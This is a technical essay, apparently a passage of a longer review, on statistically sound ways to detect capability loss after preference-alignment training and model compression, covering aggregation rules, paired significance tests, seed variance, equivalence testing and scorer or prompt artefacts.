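0.9864 × 1.0838 × 1.0211 × 1.3117 × 1.0187 × 0.6809 ≈ 0.993,

and the sixth root of that is 0.9989, which takes 60.80 down to 60.73. Mathematics fell by about a third and truthfulness rose by about a third, but losing a third and gaining a third don't cancel: 0.6809 × 1.3117 is only 0.89. The gains on ARC, HellaSwag and Winograd make up most of the rest.

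The fall of 0.07 is small, and it depends on where each benchmark's zero is set. The geometric mean multiplies scores, so a score of zero should mean no ability on the task, but a model that only guesses gets about 25% on MMLU. With the chance-corrected scores calculated earlier, the geometric mean rises from 52.22 to 52.94, which puts SimPO ahead of its starting model again.

People often multiply scores instead of adding them so that one large loss doesn't disappear into an average. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) observe that when an algorithm has to serve several decision-makers, its average score can improve while one of them loses heavily. They propose a product that favours balanced gains. In 2010 the United Nations similarly replaced the arithmetic mean of health, education and income in its Human Development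 Index with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean still allows some compensation, and one objection was that a poor country's index could rise while its life expectancy fell, if incomes grew a little.

The geometric mean is too sensitive to differences between scores near zero. RRHF's collapse in mathematics on Mistral-Base, to a GSM8K score of 4.78, lowered the geometric mean by about 14 points, from 53.90 to 39.58, which is reasonable for a failure that large. But a further fall from 4.78 to 1 would lower it by another 9 points, even though a model that gets 5% of school mathematics right is already about as useless for it as one that gets 1%. A single score of zero would make the mean zero, whatever the other five scores were.

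Multiplying the changes instead of the scores is useless because two negatives make a positive. SimPO's six changes include two drops but multiply to about 2,260, while CPO's include none and multiply to 0.2, so SimPO would rank far ahead. Weymark and Tsui also showed that once negative numbers are possible, any rule of the kind they studied must follow one person, or here one task.

### Medians and trimmed means

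Medians and trimmed means are popular for noisy benchmarks because one freak result can't move them far. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. For SimPO, that removes the gain on TruthfulQA and the loss on GSM8K, and leaves

(−0.88 + 1.42 + 1.72 + 5.04) ÷ 4 = +1.83,

which is better than the plain mean of +1.11. The median change is just as forgiving. It would still be +1.57 if SimPO had scored zero on GSM8K.

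A capability collapse is an outlier among benchmark scores, so summary rules that resist outliers, such as the median, hide the collapse the reader is looking for. These rules make more sense across repeated runs of one task, where a stray result is probably an accident.

### The lowest score and the worst drop

In the SimPO comparison, the lowest score falls sharply, by 13.79 points, from the starting model's TruthfulQA score to the SimPO model's GSM8K score. This is close to the loss on GSM8K itself only because GSM8K happened to be nearly the starting model's lowest score.

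On Llama-3-Instruct, mathematics started well above TruthfulQA, which had the lowest score at 51.66. DPO's loss of 18.88 points in mathematics therefore brought the lowest score down by only 1.85, to 49.81. The later SimPO version, which used a stronger reward model to rank its training data, is a still better example:

| Rule | Llama-3-Instruct | After the later SimPO version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
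| Arithmetic mean | 66.89 | 67.73 | +0.84 |
| Geometric mean | 66.28 | 67.31 | +1.03 |
| Median change | | | +0.40 |
| Lowest score | 51.66 | 55.65 | +3.99 |
| Worst drop | 68.69 (GSM8K) | 55.65 (GSM8K) | −13.04 |

A model that lost 13 points on mathematics passes every rule except the worst drop. The lowest score shows where the model does worst, which is often just the hardest task. Finding the largest loss requires taking the minimum of the changes in score on each task.

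Comparing changes in scores instead of the scores themselves also avoids having to decide whether 45% on TruthfulQA is a worse performance than 46% on GSM8K. Only the sizes of the losses have to be comparable across benchmarks, and averaging the scores already requires that assumption.

The drawback is that the order of two methods now depends on a third model, the starting model, which breaks Arrow's independence condition. Hall and colleagues accept this kind of exception if the designer chooses one fixed reference point openly and for a reason. An alignment comparison has an obvious reason to use one, since damage is always relative to something.

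*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) goes further and does without a common unit. It looks for a fair way to limit the output of household solar panels when the grid can't take it all. Its rule measures how far each household gets from a fallback level towards the best it could hope for, as a fraction, and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. A benchmark version, with zero as the fallback and the starting score as the target, measures the smallest share of the starting score that a method keeps on any task. SimPO keeps 68% on GSM8K and IPO keeps 49%. This measure needs a true zero on each task, but it ranks the nine methods in the same order as the worst drop in points.

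### The nine methods ranked

The table gives each method's result on Llama-3-Base, with its place among the nine in brackets.

| Method | Mean change | Geometric mean | Median change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +3.04 (1) | 64.37 (1) | +1.64 (1) | −0.44 (2) |
| SLiC-HF | +2.48 (2) | 63.75 (2) | +1.39 (4) | −0.52 (3) |
| CPO | +2.04 (3) | 63.21 (3) | +0.64 (8) | +0.10 (1) |
| RRHF | +1.97 (4) | 62.96 (4) | +1.20 (7) | −2.04 (4) |
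| KTO | +1.35 (5) | 61.89 (5) | +1.25 (6) | −7.35 (6) |
| R-DPO | +1.25 (6) | 61.74 (6) | +1.35 (5) | −7.05 (5) |
| DPO | +1.21 (7) | 61.64 (7) | +1.53 (3) | −7.65 (7) |
| SimPO | +1.11 (8) | 60.73 (8) | +1.57 (2) | −14.78 (8) |
| IPO | −2.83 (9) | 55.40 (9) | −0.70 (9) | −23.65 (9) |

ORPO ranks first by the mean. CPO ranks first when methods are compared by their worst change on any task, because it is the only one with no drop. The geometric mean puts the nine methods in the same order as the mean. The median is the most misleading, ranking SimPO second and CPO eighth.

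The mean and the worst change rank the methods in a fairly similar order here, and SimPO comes eighth by both. But the mean hides how far behind SimPO is, since it trails DPO by 0.10 points on the mean and by 7.13 points on the worst change.

Ranking methods by their worst drop has serious faults too, though. CPO ranks above ORPO because of half a point on MMLU, which could easily be noise, even though ORPO scores higher on four of the other five tasks and the same on ARC. The worst drop also doesn't measure what the training was meant to improve. On the 805-question chat test, CPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 6.2% to 12.3%, and SimPO raised it to 22.0%. An untouched copy of the starting model would come second in the last column, with a worst change of zero.

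The last row of the comparability table suggests mixing the mean with the minimum. With a weight of γ on the worst change and 1 − γ on the mean change, SimPO's result is 1.11 − 15.89γ, so any γ above 0.07 turns its mean gain into a combined loss.

Roberts identifies a limit to such mixtures. If a rule gives the same ranking after any change of unit and zero point applied equally to all scores, it must treat large inequalities as scaled-up small ones. If it ranks (8, 14) equal to (10, 10), it must also rank (6, 18) equal to (10, 10). So if some set of gains offsets a 2-point loss in a mixture, gains ten times as large must offset a 20-point loss. Someone worried about collapse will often want to accept the first trade and refuse the second, because a model that is slightly worse at arithmetic is still usable. Distinguishing the two requires a standard from outside the scores, such as the lowest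 accuracy at which the model is still fit for the job.

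## Separating a real drop from sampling noise

CPO's worst drop was half a point smaller than ORPO's, a difference that could easily be due to the choice of test questions, but SimPO's 14.78-point drop in mathematics is almost certainly too large for that explanation. Distinguishing a real drop from sampling noise requires an estimate of how much a score varies by chance.

### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that its makers could have used. A different draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

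√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of the change between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the starting model scored 46.32%, with a standard error of 1.37 points, and the SimPO model scored 31.54%, with a standard error of 1.28 points. The drop is 14.78 points, nearly eight times its standard error of 1.88. The table also lists three other drops, including one on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, from a comparison discussed in a later section.

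| Test | Questions | Before | After | Fall | Standard error | Fall ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, SimPO | 1,319 | 46.32 | 31.54 | 14.78 | 1.88 | 7.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| MMLU, SimPO | 14,042 | 64.88 | 64.00 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval, NICE selection | 164 | 84.15 | 79.27 | 4.88 | 4.26 | 1.1 |

The AIME score fell by nearly twice as many points as the GSM8K score, but its drop is about two and a half standard errors, which is far weaker evidence of a real loss. NICE's loss in programming is barely more than one standard error. ORPO's loss of 0.44 points on MMLU is less than one standard error, so CPO's lead over ORPO on the worst drop means very little.

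These formulas assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If nothing had really changed, the chance of a gap as large as the AIME fall would be 1.4% using the bell curve, but 3.9% using Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly.

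The formulas also assume that questions are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error in Miller's data.

### Counting flips

A benchmark gives both models the same questions, and the calculation above throws that information away. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the item flips. Here is an invented result on 1,000 questions:

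| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 675 | 325 | 1,000 |

The score fell from 70% to 67.5%. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples, the change has a standard error of 2.07 points, and chance would produce a fall at least this large about 11% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 95 questions, out of 1,000, whose results changed. If the method had no real effect, each of those results would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the probability of 60 or more going from right to wrong would be about 0.7%.

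Pairing is sharper because some questions are hard for both models and others are easy for both. That variation makes each score uncertain, but it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With *F* and *B* again standing for the shares of questions that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the paired standard error is

√((*F* + *B* − (*F* − *B*)²) / *n*),

or 0.97 points in the example, less than half the unpaired figure.

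Published scores give only a range for the statistical significance of a drop, because they don't show how many questions flipped between right and wrong. SimPO's loss on GSM8K is between 6 and 15 paired standard errors, which is clearly more than noise anywhere in that range. On AIME, the number of right answers fell from 12 to 4. If 8 questions flipped to wrong and none to right, the one-sided probability of a drop this large by chance is 0.4%. With 12 flips to wrong and 4 to right, it is 3.8%. NICE lost a net 8 answers on HumanEval, which would pass the usual 5% threshold only if no more than 18 of the 164 questions flipped.

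*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-sided version of McNemar's test for checking whether compression has damaged a model. Compression usually means quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Across six benchmarks with 25,282 questions, running the same command again on Llama-3.1 8B flipped 1.3% of the answers, and changing the hardware or the serving software flipped up to 2.8%. The test flagged none of these harmless changes. It flagged a version that stored the model's attention cache in 8 bits, which lost 0.79 points with 9.0% of answers flipped. Another 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of answers, but its score didn't fall because at least as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

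With a 70-billion-parameter model, the test detected a loss of only 0.29 points (p = 0.025). Kübler and colleagues present losses of this size as confidently detected, which is a little generous. They count a version as degraded if any one of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 15%.

### Questions, answers and training runs

Standard errors computed across benchmark questions leave out two other sources of random variation. A model that samples its output can answer the same question differently each time, and repeating the same training recipe can produce a different model.

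Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation in the answers from variation in the questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variation in the answers. On HumanEval, with scores near 50%, a difference between two models has to reach about 11 points to pass the 5% significance threshold, or 8 points if their results are paired by question. With both pairing and averaging, the difference needed falls to between 2 and 4 points.

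Repeating a test on the same questions can give a false sense of precision. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 answers per question had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points from one set of samples to the next. This spread is a good measure of how consistently the models answer those 30 problems, but a different 30 problems could still move the score by several points.

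Variation between training runs can be larger than sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some initial weights. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point range is more than twice the usual 95% margin of error for a test of that size, which is plus or minus 3.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than the range between seeds.

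An overall score can also hide seed noise. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on problems with four events. Two KTO runs differed by 6.5 points on those problems and by 2.5 points overall.

Whether seed noise matters depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to use one particular trained model can ignore it, because they will run only that model. The claim that SimPO damages mathematical ability is about the method, so testing it takes several training runs. If SimPO's results varied between seeds as much as the Greek model's did, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the standard error of its GSM8K loss would rise from 1.9 to about 4.8 points, and the loss would shrink from nearly eight standard errors to three. The 4.4-point figure is borrowed from another model and based on three runs, so this is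 only a rough estimate of the uncertainty in a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of one run, as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute.

A standard error of this kind does not account for changes in how the test is run. Qu and colleagues report a gain of 3.34 points for SimPO on Llama-3-Base, while Meng and colleagues report a loss of 14.78, a difference far larger than the choice of questions could explain. In Kübler and colleagues' study, the score of one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 57% to 18%. That drop is far too large to be sampling noise, but they traced it to a probable bug in the serving software.

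### The worst drop exaggerates

Suppose a method changes nothing, and a researcher tests it on 20 tasks, each with a standard error of 1.9 points, and reports the largest drop. Some scores will fall by chance. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected largest drop is 1.87 × 1.9, or about 3.5 points. With six tasks it would be 2.4 points, so testing on more tasks makes the same harmless method look worse.

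Sampling noise is larger on smaller tests. MMLU's 57 subjects have an average of about 250 questions each. If 15% of answers flip between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, the standard error of the score change for a typical subject is about 2.5 points, and the expected worst drop among the subjects is nearly 6 points.

Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse, because it also inflates the best result in a group. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) explains that the bias is greatest when many candidates are close together, and its correction shrinks as one candidate moves further from the rest. SimPO's drop on GSM8K is so far below its other changes that selection hardly inflates it. A worst drop of 3 points among 20 similar changes is much more suspect.

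One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to be right at once. For 20 tasks, that means 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, or 5.7 points instead of 3.7. The "max drop" test of Kübler and colleagues also accounts for testing many tasks at once. It takes the task whose fall is largest relative to its standard error, then simulates coin tosses for the flips on every task to see how often chance alone produces a fall that extreme on any of them. In their simulations, this test was the best of three at finding damage confined to one task, while pooling all the questions was best when the damage was spread out. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points across all the questions, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 21%, compared with 1.4% for the max drop test.

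Shrinkage pulls each observed change towards the average change, and pulls harder when the measurement is noisy. If true changes vary between tasks with a standard deviation of τ and each has a standard error of *s*, a simple version multiplies each change's distance from the average by

τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

With an average of zero, τ at 2 points and *s* at 1.9, the factor is 0.53, so an observed fall of 3.5 points becomes 1.8. Shrinkage works well when the changes cluster around the average. A capability collapse doesn't fit that pattern, and the same factor would reduce SimPO's 14.78-point loss to 7.8. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments, partly to guard against wrong assumptions of this sort. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that when there was a clear winner, the uncorrected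 estimate often had the smallest error.

The most convincing way to check a flagged drop is to test the task again on new questions. Those questions played no part in choosing the task, so the new estimate has no selection bias. Rerunning the old questions doesn't remove the bias, because it reuses the same unlucky sample. If new questions are hard to get, a researcher can set aside half of the original ones at the start for the retest, though each half's standard error will be about 1.4 times that of the full set.

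### Showing that an ability survived

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a method did no harm, though papers often report it that way. NICE's drop on HumanEval is not significant in an unpaired test, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.2 points to a gain of 3.5. If a benchmark has few enough questions, no drop will be significant, however large it is.

An equivalence test assumes, until the data show otherwise, that the true change is at least as large as a margin *m*, which the researcher declares before seeing the results. In the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure, one test checks whether the data rule out a loss of *m* or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of *m* or more, each with a 5% error rate. The data rule out both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −*m* and +*m*.

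A gain in mathematics is no reason to reject an alignment method, so only the test for losses matters here. This one-sided version is a non-inferiority test, and a method passes if

observed change − 1.645 × standard error > −*m*.

In the invented example above, the left side is −2.5 − 1.6 = −4.1 points, so the model passes with a 5-point margin and fails with a 2-point margin. It is also significantly worse than before, but a real loss can still be small enough to accept. SimPO's change on MMLU gives −0.88 − 0.94 = −1.82, which would pass a 2-point margin even without pairing. This supports Meng and colleagues' view that the model kept its general knowledge, at least as measured by the total score.

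The same logic applies to training runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) re-examine an earlier comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. In their simulation, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of passing. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

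### How many questions a margin needs

For a non-inferiority test with a 5% error rate and 80% power (the chance of passing when the method has truly changed nothing), the number of questions is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *f* / *m*²,

where *f* is the share of answers that flip. With 15% flipping and a 2-point margin, that is 6.18 × 0.15 / 0.0004, or about 2,300 questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many. So does a true loss of 1 point, because the test then has only 1 point of room left. The full two-sided test needs about 3,200 questions, since it can fail at either end.

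Turned round, the formula gives the smallest margin that a benchmark can support, again with 15% of answers flipping.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 17.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.7 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.8 |

The AIME figure is rough because the formula uses a normal approximation. Even so, 30 questions are too few to show that a model's math accuracy stayed within 5 points of its original level.

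The flip rate has to come from real models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of answers that flipped was 12% overall and 7.7% on GSM8K. Alignment training can flip a much larger share. With SimPO, at least 14.78% of GSM8K answers flipped.

### Many tasks at once

If 20 independent tasks are each tested at the 5% level and none has truly changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" fall. The standard response is to require stronger evidence for each task. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and Holm's is a slightly less strict variant.

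Correcting for multiple comparisons is sensible when the risk is reporting a difference that isn't there. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairwise comparisons of MMLU scores among nine well-known models. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were significant before the correction but not after it, so the corrected results don't support declaring a winner in those three pairs.

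When the aim is to find damage, missing it is worse than raising a false alarm. With 20 tasks, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.25%. The AIME fall from 12 right answers to 4 can't reach that under McNemar's test, because the p-value is 0.4% even if no wrong answer became right. The corrected table would therefore list the task as "not significant" even though the model lost two thirds of its right answers. It seems better to run a fresh test on any task whose drop is significant before correction than to dismiss the drop because it isn't significant afterward.

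Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if a method must pass on every task to be approved. A method that has truly lowered performance on one task by more than the margin will pass that task's test at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass other tests cannot raise its chance of approval. Yuan's study of DPO, described in the next section, relies on this argument for its three tasks.

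Requiring a method to pass the test on every task can also reject harmless methods. If each of 20 independent tests has 80% power, a harmless method passes all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 5,800 questions per task instead of 2,300, at the same margin and flip rate. A team that can't run that many questions can protect fewer tasks or accept wider margins. Accepting a method because it passed most of its tests would again let good results on some tasks make up for a drop on another, which the rule was meant to prevent.

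### An audit of "near-lossless" claims

Developers of compressed models have claimed for years that compression preserves ability, usually with phrases such as "negligible degradation". In August 2026, Singh audited 16 of these claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None had a margin stated in advance. Ten included no number, and the other six included the measured result.

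Five of the claims came with too little information for any numerical check. Singh compared the other eleven with the number of questions needed for a 2-point margin, and ten had enough. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced a compression method called GPTQ, used 1,838 questions against an estimated 2,010, and whether it falls short depends on a flip rate that the paper didn't report. So most of these evaluations were large enough to support a claim that nobody had properly stated. (Singh describes the requirement as one for the two-sided test, but the formula is the one for the one-sided test given above. At that size the two-sided test has only about 60% power, and 80% would take nearly 40% more questions.)

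The wider collection of 1,707 comparisons looks less reassuring, partly because many of them used small tests. Among older models compressed by volunteers, 5% of comparisons passed the 2-point equivalence test, 27% showed a significant difference, and about 69% were undecided. For newer versions released by one vendor, 78% were undecided. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

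Singh also compared two compression methods on four models and two benchmarks, repeating each comparison with five random samples of the text used to tune the compression. In five of the eight comparisons, changing only the sample changed which method won.

None of the 16 sources had released the individual answers for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test on any of the claims. Those answers take up a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

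## Ruling out the scorer, the prompt and the training setting

Researchers can read saved answers as well as run paired tests on them. A drop of ten standard errors can still come from a scorer that marks the trained model's answers incorrectly, or from a prompt that happens to suit the starting model better. Researchers can also miss a real loss if they try only one scorer, prompt or training setting. The checks below go from those that need only the saved answers to those that need new training runs.

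### Reading the failed answers

The place to begin is with the questions that flipped from right to wrong, and in particular with how those answers end. If many stop in mid-sentence, the model hit the limit on answer length. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with seven different limits and changed nothing else. Five of the results are:

| Limit, in tokens | Answers that hit the limit | Accuracy |
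|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A comparison can be unfair even when both models have the same output limit, because alignment training often changes how much a model writes. At 256 tokens, a method that only made the model wordier would seem to have made it worse at mathematics. The problem is greater for models that reason at length before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens for reasoning and scored 8.4%. Verma advises raising the limit until almost no answer reaches it and the score levels off, and reporting the share of cut-off answers with every score.

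Some overlong answers are a real fault, though. *vSkipper* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their layers to save computing time, found that one such model got stuck repeating its answer line on 2.2% of 500 GSM8K prompts, while the original model never did. Raising the limit would not fix this, because the model would just keep repeating itself.

### Rescoring the same answers

The next thing to rule out is the parser, the part of the scorer that picks the final answer out of the text. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B answers with three parsers, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, a pattern-matching parser gave Llama-3.3-70B 57% on GSM8K, while human graders gave it 92%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a model that scored 0.3% when its whole answer had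 to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

Training changes the form of a model's answers, so a parser can misread one model far more often than another and distort the comparison. *vSkipper* shows this happening in both directions with a model that skips layers, which isn't an alignment method but raises the same parsing problem. The test software offers two parsers for GSM8K. The strict one accepts only a number straight after four hash signs, and it couldn't read 20.5% of the original model's answers or 9.2% of the layer-skipping model's. The flexible one takes the last number in the text. It misread none of the original model's answers but 2.9% of the layer-skipping model's, because that model sometimes added a closing line such as "Confidence: 95%". Skipping layers raised the score by 5.31 points under the strict parser and lowered it by 5.53 under the flexible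 one. Using the strict parser wherever it finds an answer and the flexible one elsewhere gives a loss of 3.26 points.

Strict and flexible parsing also give different results when alignment methods are compared. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics and scored its GSM8K answers with both parsers. The last column below adds the two scores to give an upper limit on the share of answers that at least one parser marked correct. The share would reach that limit only if the parsers never accepted the same answer.

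| Version | Strict parser | Flexible parser | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.69 | 62.93 | 73.62 |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 | 62.32 |
| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 | 59.36 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 | 47.46 |

By the strict parser, SFT gained 7 points, and by the flexible one it lost 19. The last column settles the direction. The flexible parser alone credits the starting model with 62.93%, and the SFT version can't exceed 62.32% even with both parsers' help. Someone who used only the strict parser would have reported an improvement and missed the loss. (Both parsers could still overlook right answers in some third form, which is why reading comes first.)

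A language model can also act as the judge. In *EuroLLM-22B*, a model judge gave Llama-3.3-70B a score of 92.33%, almost the same as the human graders did. A judge's error rate can differ between models, so it helps to check a sample of its verdicts by hand for each version.

### Changing the prompt

It makes sense to fix the scorer before testing prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier work came from rigid answer matching, and that scores varied much less when a language model judged the answers. On the MATH benchmark, where the usual rule-based scorer recognises equivalent expressions, its scores were about as steady as the judge's.

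Scores still depend somewhat on the test setup, especially the chat template, the set of markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. *CaLLM* (2026) tested Gemma 3 with a generic template and with its own. On eight tasks, the mean score was 0.31 with the generic template and 0.21 with Gemma's. On 19 tasks, the two means were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but Gemma's template lowered scores on tasks that ask for written text and raised them by about as much on tasks that ask for a choice. A model's own template is not a safe default. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it lowered accuracy for all six models tested.

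A fair check is to score both the starting model and the trained model under each of the two templates. If the score drops under only one template, the drop depends on how well the prompt matches the training. Meng and colleagues suggested such a mismatch as one cause of SimPO's loss in mathematics, and this check would test that directly.

### Adding worked examples

A few worked examples in the prompt show the model how to answer, so they help to distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that doesn't give it in the expected form. Harmon and colleagues tested models that had been trained further on code. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given chat-style prompts, but much less when the prompts included worked examples.

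Worked examples may restore correct answers without restoring their format. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compared the untuned Gemma 2 9B model with its instruction-tuned version. Worked examples raised the untuned model's accuracy by 20 to 54 points, depending on the task, but at most 22% of its answers had the numbered steps that the tuned version reliably produces.

Restricting the form of the answer is another way to run this check. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that common-sense scores were 3.0 points lower in all twelve of the models they had trained to reason in Greek. When they asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Agreement among the twelve models couldn't expose a fault that all the tests shared.

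Harmon and colleagues point out that in tests of truthfulness or safety, examples in the prompt would bias the behaviour under test. A loss that disappears with examples may also still affect most users, who don't supply any. SimPO's loss in mathematics on Llama-3-Instruct was smaller with examples but didn't disappear.

### An artefact and a real loss in the same training runs

Yuan applied several of these checks in a study of DPO published in November 2026. The starting model was a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on questions about US company filings. Yuan trained it further on 549 preference pairs, using DPO with a supervised term. About two thirds of the pairs favoured long analytical answers over shorter ones without figures or dates, and the rest favoured the right software tool over a wrong one.

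Yuan repeated the training with eight seeds and tested each resulting model on three tasks of 160 items. For extraction, the model had to copy a company's ticker symbol, a section name and a date from a passage. For the second task, it had to write a tool call in JSON, a structured data format. For routing, it had to reply with one of five labels. Yuan used an equivalence test with a preregistered margin of 5 points.

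| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, over items | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Extraction passed. JSON failed narrowly because its interval extends past −5, and routing failed by a wide margin. The mean of the three changes is −11.4 points, which is not representative of any of them.

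Partway through training, extraction had also seemed to collapse, averaging 61.6% across seeds with a scorer that required an exact match. In the run Yuan examined most closely, 69 of the 72 failures had the right ticker and date but gave the section as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or differed in a similar way. Once the scorer accepted equivalent section names, the average rose to 98.8%, slightly above the starting model's.

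The routing loss is not an artefact of invalid labels, which Yuan counted separately from valid but wrong ones. Midway through training, 19.6% of replies were labels the model made up, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, this had fallen to 10.6%, while wrong choices among the five real labels had risen to 25.8%. Even if every invalid label counted as correct, routing would still be nearly 20 points below its starting score.

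The verdicts also depend on when training stops. Halfway through training, JSON accuracy averaged 89.1% over the eight seeds, a drop of almost 10 points, but it had recovered most of that loss by the final step.

The study's main limitation is that its results may not generalise. It covers one small model, three tasks with rigid answer formats and artificial preference pairs, and the training adjusted only 0.034% of the parameters. Yuan ran no version without the supervised term, so that term's effect is unknown. At least 81 of the 160 extraction items shared a company and section with the filings behind the preference pairs, which may have helped preserve performance on that task. Yuan also didn't test how much accuracy would be recovered by restricting the routing replies to the five valid labels.

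The preregistration also has weaknesses. Yuan had already seen pilot results for two of the eight seeds, and wrote the tolerant scoring rule after the false collapse appeared in the pilot. Neither seems to explain the result, since the other six seeds give changes of −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50, and the rule only accepts different ways of writing the same section name. The plan's dates can be checked only against Yuan's own records, because the repository didn't become public until October 2026.

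### Repeating the comparison at several model sizes

A method can pass every check above at one model size and behave differently at another. Li compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion. The comparison took about 240 training runs, all using the same software. The training problems came from GSM8K, so the training targeted mathematics, and side effects have to be measured on other tests.

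The table shows GSM8K scores for the five methods that learn from a fixed set of answers. Li didn't publish a flexible score for the larger starting model.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict parser | 7 billion, strict parser | 7 billion, flexible parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.16 | 75.82 | |
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
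| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO ranks last of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion by the strict parser. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but three other things complicate that explanation.

Li updated all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7 billion parameters. To check whether this mattered, Li ran both techniques at 3 billion and found almost no difference. This is weak evidence because the strict parser rejected most answers from every version at that size.

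A software bug gave every run the same order of training data, so runs with different seeds came out identical. Li fixed it and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds each, and SimPO's score fell from 43.44 to an average of 38.67. Most methods have only one corrected run at 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion results amount to one run per method. SimPO leads DPO by 1.97 points at 7 billion, about 1.4 standard errors, using a standard error that doesn't include variation between runs.

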